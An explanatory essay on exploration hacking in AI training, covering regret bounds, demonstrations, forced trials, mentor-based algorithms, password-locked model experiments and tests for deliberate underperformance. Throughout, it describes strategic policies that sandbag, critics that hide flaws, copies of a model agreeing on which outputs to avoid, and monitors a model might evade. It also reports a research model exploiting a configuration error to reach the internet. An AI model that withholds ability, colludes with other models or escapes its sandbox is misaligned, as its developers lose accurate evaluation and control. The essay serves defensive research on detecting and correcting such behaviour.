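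Regret bounds also do little to limit when errors happen. If a bound allows a total loss of 1,000 points and the system has lost none so far, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly, at one point each, without breaking the bound. A good record therefore doesn't guarantee that the next answer, or even one of the next thousand, will be right.

For some tasks, a guarantee about the average is enough because developers can repeat the task and keep the best result. For example, developers might use one model to search another for weaknesses, where a failed search only wastes time. If the bound allows at most 1,000 failures over the whole run, at least one of any 1,001 searches must succeed, and 1,001 may be a tiny fraction of all the searches in training.

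Repetition doesn't help with a decision that people act on immediately, such as whether to trust a particular safety report. Some of the regret that the bound allows may also occur only after deployment, when a change in the inputs causes errors that training never had to correct. People then have to provide new feedback, perhaps much more slowly than the system makes decisions.

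## Can exploration be supplied from outside the policy?

Developers can take over part of the search. They can write good outputs for the policy to imitate, collect them from other models, make the policy's choices more random, or replace some of its choices with alternatives. Each method has drawbacks, and none can find an output that no person, model or random process involved could produce.

### Demonstrations and edits

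Demonstrations can raise the probability of a good output until on-policy training can take over. In the two-action example, on-policy training needs about 10 million updates to raise the good action's probability from one in a million to one half. About 92 supervised updates on demonstrations would raise the probability to 1%, after which on-policy training would need only about 1,100 more to reach one half.

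Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests training the policy to imitate good human examples of its tasks before starting reinforcement learning. The policy's outputs are then about as good as the human examples from the start, so it can mainly hold back improvements on them. For AI critics and debaters, people can insert flaws into arguments and train the models to point them out. This directly addresses the critic that reports nothing, at least for flaws that people know about.

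People can't always write a complete example. Few could write, for example, the long chain of reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Redwood Research therefore also suggests scoring parts of a task separately, and making small corrections to the model's own attempts and training it to imitate the corrected versions.

Human corrections and separate scores for each choice can both greatly shorten the search. The earlier model, with a 10% chance of making each of ten correct choices, succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If a person corrects eight of the choices, the model has to get only the other two right, which it does once in a hundred attempts. If people can score each choice separately, the model needs about ten tries per choice, or about 100 in total.

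However, people can only score or correct individual steps they understand. Redwood Research expects the steps to become much harder to understand if future models reason in internal numerical states instead of readable text.

Demonstrations are also limited by what people can do. Suppose the best output is worth 0.1ρ more than the default action, as in the earlier example, and the best that people can write is worth 0.06ρ more. Over a million decisions, demonstrations would reduce the missed benefit from 100,000ρ to 40,000ρ. An ordinary policy might then improve on the human examples by itself, but a strategic one could stay at the human level and miss another 40,000ρ in every further million decisions.

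### Several models

Redwood Research also proposes training a varied group of models together and updating all of them on the best output that any of them finds. No single policy can then keep an output out of training by refusing to produce it. Suppose one of five assistants explains itself plainly 1% of the time and the other four never do. If each assistant writes 500 explanations, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be plain. That explanation then serves as a demonstration for all five.

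The benefit depends on how much the models differ. If each model independently has a 90% chance of avoiding a particular good output, five models all avoid it 59% of the time, and twenty models 12% of the time. If the models all avoid the same outputs, the figure stays at 90% however many there are. Models trained on mostly the same data probably fall in between.

Strategic models would have to agree on exactly which outputs to avoid. Redwood Research points out that if one of them produced such an output and training corrected the whole group, they would have to agree on a new set of outputs to avoid. This might be difficult for different models but could be easier for copies of the same model.

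This method also needs a scorer that can identify the best output. If one model produces an error that the scorer rates highly, training spreads the error to all of them. If no model in the group can produce a good output, adding more samples doesn't help.

### Making the policy more random

UK AISI asks whether entropy bonuses, or limits on how far a policy may move from its starting model, could prevent exploration hacking without making training much less efficient.

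The two-action example shows why a bonus may not be enough. Like the reward, the bonus affects the logit in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the good action. When p is one in a million, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 makes the update about 2.4 times as large, which reduces the number of updates the policy needs from 10 million to about 4.4 million.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar weakness. Suppose half of an assistant's explanations were plain before training. If the trained model never gives a plain one, the usual penalty is ln 2 times its weight, or only 0.014 points of reward at a weight of 0.02. The penalty hardly grows as plain explanations go from rare to absent.

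Developers have more direct control over the sampling temperature. Doubling it halves the logit in the two-action example, so the good action's probability rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. A strategic policy could compensate by making the good action rarer still. If its probability were one in a trillion, doubling the temperature would raise it only to about one in a million.

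Adding much randomness also makes long texts incoherent. Suppose the policy gives the right next token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 50,000 others. Doubling the temperature reduces the right token's probability to about 4%, so a reply of 100 tokens would be mostly nonsense. A smaller increase does less damage but adds less exploration.

### The price of forced trials

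Developers can guarantee that an alternative gets tried by having a separate program choose it in place of the policy's output. Suppose they write K alternatives, such as ten sets of instructions for handling complaints. The program tries each one n times, then uses whichever had the best average score to make the remaining decisions.

Each trial loses at most ρ, so all the trials together cost at most ρKn. After n trials, the average score of an alternative is typically wrong by about ρ/√n. The program may therefore choose an alternative that is worse than the best by about this much, which costs about ρT/√n over T decisions. The total regret is about

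`ρKn + ρT/√n`

More trials increase the first term and reduce the second. The terms are equal when n is (T/K)^(2/3), and the total is then 2ρK^(1/3)T^(2/3). With ten alternatives and a million decisions, the program tries each alternative about 2,150 times. The trials contribute up to 21,500ρ of regret and the remaining errors contribute about the same, so total regret is about 43,000ρ, or 4.3% of the greatest possible loss.

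This method is called explore-first. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a bound of the same order for it, apart from a factor that grows with the cube root of log T. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), spreading the trials out over time on a fixed schedule gives the same T^(2/3) rate, and doing better requires adapting the schedule to the results. For example, the program could drop an alternative once it is clearly worse than another. EXP3 also adapts to the results.

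The following table compares the losses when feedback is immediate and the omitted constants are set to 1. The first column of losses is for a policy that never tries an output worth 0.1ρ more than its usual one.

| Decisions | Never tries the better output | Fixed schedule, ten alternatives | EXP3, ten alternatives | Christiano's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000ρ | 43,000ρ | 6,800ρ | 1,000ρ |
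| 100 million | 10,000,000ρ | 930,000ρ | 68,000ρ | 10,000ρ |

Forced trials are therefore worthwhile when developers can write a short list that contains a good alternative, but the loss they cause grows with the length of the list. With a thousand alternatives, the loss under the fixed schedule is about 200,000ρ over a million decisions, more than the policy would have lost by never trying the better output.

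The loss also rises if different requests need different alternatives. With ten alternatives and 100 equally common kinds of request, the fixed schedule again loses about 200,000ρ, because the program has to find the best alternative separately for each kind.

The guarantee also covers only the alternatives that developers supply. If an output they left out is worth 0.1ρ more than the best one they supplied, the system still loses 0.1ρ at every decision.

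All of these calculations assume that the loss from a trial is at most ρ, so exploration does little harm only if training itself is low-stakes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access.

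### Asking a mentor

Developers can't list alternatives for a situation they haven't foreseen. Plaut and colleagues' *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lets a mentor, such as a doctor overseeing an AI surgeon, supply an action when such a situation arises.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why an agent may need outside help. The agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. On its own, it can't learn which is which without taking one, and it can't undo that choice. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside information, but a mentor who knows the right action can provide it.

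Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent's current policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If it finds none that is similar enough, it asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks the mentor at random times, so that the policy keeps learning in familiar situations.

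In the third step, the mentor decides what to do in unfamiliar situations, so exploration does not depend on the policy. The fourth step is reasonably safe because the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar situation.

The mentor's answers also provide a limited form of full feedback, because when the mentor shows what they would do, the algorithm can check every candidate policy against that answer, including policies it has never used. Suppose a learner makes at most 10 mistakes in predicting the mentor's choice when it sees that choice at every step. If it sees the choice at a random 1% of steps instead, Plaut and colleagues' first theorem limits the expected number of mistakes to 1,000 over a million steps.

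For the complete algorithm, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

`T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))`

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This is slower than T for any n, so the agent eventually needs the mentor less and less often. The next table shows how long that takes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions (n) | Bound after a million decisions, as a share of T | Decisions until the share falls to 10% |
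|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

Describing a language model's situation would take far more than ten dimensions, so the bound has little practical value for it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is barely slower than T when n is large. They suggest that giving the agent an initial set of examples could improve the rate a lot, since the agent would no longer have to cover every kind of situation by asking.

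Their proof makes several strong assumptions. The mentor's action has to remain nearly as good in similar situations, the agent has to see everything relevant about its situation, and the mentor's behaviour has to match some policy in a known and sufficiently simple class. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly. This is comparable to detecting every unfamiliar input, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. If developers used this method with a language model, they would need a separate program to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a policy that did this itself could avoid asking the mentor for help.

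The regret in this theorem compares the agent with its mentor, who may be far from optimal. An agent that also observes rewards can do better than its mentor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an agent can delegate decisions to an advisor who only has to avoid catastrophic actions and take a nearly optimal action with some positive probability. The agent can learn to approach the optimal policy by observing which of the advisor's actions earn the most reward.

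This moves the exploration assumption from the agent to the advisor. An advisor who takes a nearly optimal action 5% of the time reveals one in about 20 delegated decisions, but one who does so once in a million times may need a million. The essay also calls it unrealistic to assume that a human advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. Its results cover only environments with a finite number of states.

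### Does one correction generalise?

So far, exploration supplied from outside the policy can cover only outputs that people or other models can produce. It could cover more if training the policy to stop withholding one behaviour also made it withhold less in general.

Redwood Research considers this question central. Suppose a policy deliberately avoids an action, but developers find a good example of that action and train the policy on it. The policy will then take that action more often, and it may also start trying other actions it had been avoiding. If it does, training can reinforce those too, which may lead the policy to try still more, a process Redwood Research calls a cascade.

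A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of this effect. Suppose a policy withholds many kinds of output, and each correction leads it to start producing r more kinds on average, which training then reinforces with the same effect. If r is 0.5, the policy starts producing an average of two kinds per correction, including the corrected one. If r is 0.9, it starts producing ten. If r is greater than 1, corrections could spread to almost everything the policy withholds, including outputs that no person could have demonstrated.

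Redwood Research gives an example of how a correction might reach such outputs. An AI critic withholds only criticisms that it thinks no human could make. Because people inserted one of the flaws it hides, they can train it to report that flaw. The correction might then generalise to flaws that people couldn't have found. To prevent this, the critic would have to learn to report the inserted flaw while still hiding the others, which may be a hard policy to maintain.

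Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained language models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore good performance without the password.

Demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, possibly because each answer contains so little information.

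Corrections also generalised between subjects. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task, performance on the other parts usually recovered about as well as with 512 demonstrations from the whole task. This often worked even when each part had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject where the model had never hidden its ability weren't very effective, so developers can't count on harmless practice tasks to restore performance on the tasks they care about.

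The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When they came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than that model but still below its own full ability. On code criticism, even the best available demonstrations didn't restore full performance. This is discouraging for debate, where developers need critics to do more than people can demonstrate.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations. In one method, they had the model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and code criticism. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that rarely solved the problems, because there were too few correct solutions to reinforce. When the locked model produced random tokens instead, reinforcement learning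 produced no improvement.

Redwood Research finds in these results some evidence against a rapid cascade, since reinforcement learning was reasonably efficient but not extremely so. If a few mediocre demonstrations had generally stopped a model from holding back, they should also have raised its performance above their own quality, but any such effect was small and inconsistent.

Unlike a strategic policy, password-locked models follow a simple rule that their developers put there, and they probably don't understand that they are underperforming. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that real models might explore too little to reveal a hidden ability. In a small experiment, restoring performance took two to four times as much data when models had learned to hide abilities during their original training as when fine-tuning had added the behaviour later.

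Later work supports the use of demonstrations. Jang and colleagues cite Hofstätter and others (2025), who compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models and found that fine-tuning generally worked best. Jang and colleagues then tested models that followed deliberate strategies for underperforming, which is closer to exploration hacking. On a coding task, they trained these models to imitate a smaller model's solutions, keeping only the good ones. This restored full performance within about 100 training steps, even in a model on which reinforcement learning had failed. In a separate test, the recovery carried over to a second set of questions on a related subject.

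This is encouraging for developers who have a weaker model they trust, because they can use its best outputs as demonstrations for a stronger one. But Jang and colleagues expected the result, since they had produced the underperformance by narrow fine-tuning, which further training can easily undo. They also had plenty of good examples of the behaviour they wanted to restore. None of these experiments shows whether a few corrections would make a strategic policy reveal abilities that neither people nor trusted models have.

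### Evidence that exploration was sufficient

If corrections don't reliably generalise, developers need some other way to tell whether a policy has tried its best strategies. An exploration guarantee would provide one without requiring them to define or detect scheming. Buhl and colleagues see this as an advantage, because reward is much easier to define than a hidden goal.

One proposal uses best-of-n sampling from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration could find. Suppose a trusted model has a 2% chance of solving each task in a set of similar tasks on any given attempt. The best of 100 attempts will succeed 87% of the time. If a more capable policy succeeds only 40% of the time after long training, its exploration has probably missed some available reward. If it succeeds 90% of the time, it passes the test, but it might have been able to reach 99%. If the trusted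 model never solves the tasks, the test gives no information about how well the policy should do.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest training a second model to predict how much a policy would gain from more exploration. This model could learn from cases where developers know what the policy missed, and running it would take less compute than repeated best-of-n sampling. But its predictions would be least reliable for abilities beyond those in its training data, which are also the abilities developers can't check in other ways.

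In debate, developers can test one debater, Alice, by keeping her fixed while they continue to train her opponent, Bob. If Alice's average reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't neglecting good strategies. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, Bob has found weaknesses that the original training missed. But the test only works if Bob explores. The two debaters may be copies of the same model, so both might avoid the same arguments, and Alice's reward would then stay at 0.5.

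Other proposals rely on the network's internal structure, which developers might use to explain why training has stopped making progress or to identify additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a guarantee will need new techniques of this kind.

A simpler internal test adds random noise to the model's parameters. Noise normally makes a model worse, so if performance improves, the noise may have disrupted a strategy for underperforming. Redwood Research says a similar approach didn't help in earlier work. But in Jang and colleagues' tests, moderate noise improved the performance of models built to underperform, while larger amounts damaged all their abilities. A lack of improvement doesn't show that the model is performing as well as it can, since a strategy for underperforming might survive the noise.

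Developers can also look for suspicious patterns in behaviour. Redwood Research suggests checking whether larger models do worse than smaller ones on tasks where they might have an incentive to underperform. Another check is to describe the same research task once as safety work and once as work on making AI more capable. A large difference in performance would be concerning, because the description shouldn't affect it much.

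Jang and colleagues had another AI model rate outputs for signs of deliberate underperformance. This monitor reliably distinguished the models built to underperform from smaller models that lacked the ability, even when it saw only their final answers and short justifications. But the underperforming models weren't trained to evade it, and Jang and colleagues consider stealthier models an important subject for future work.

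None of these methods yet provides a guarantee, and the required precision is hard to reach. Over a million decisions, Christiano's bound of 1,000ρ allows an average loss of 0.001ρ per decision. If scores vary by about ρ, developers would need about a million scored outputs to estimate the average that precisely. With 10,000 outputs, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.01ρ, so a total loss of 10,000ρ over the million decisions could go undetected. Better tests could reduce the number of outputs needed, but any test that compares scores also needs something that can produce the better output.
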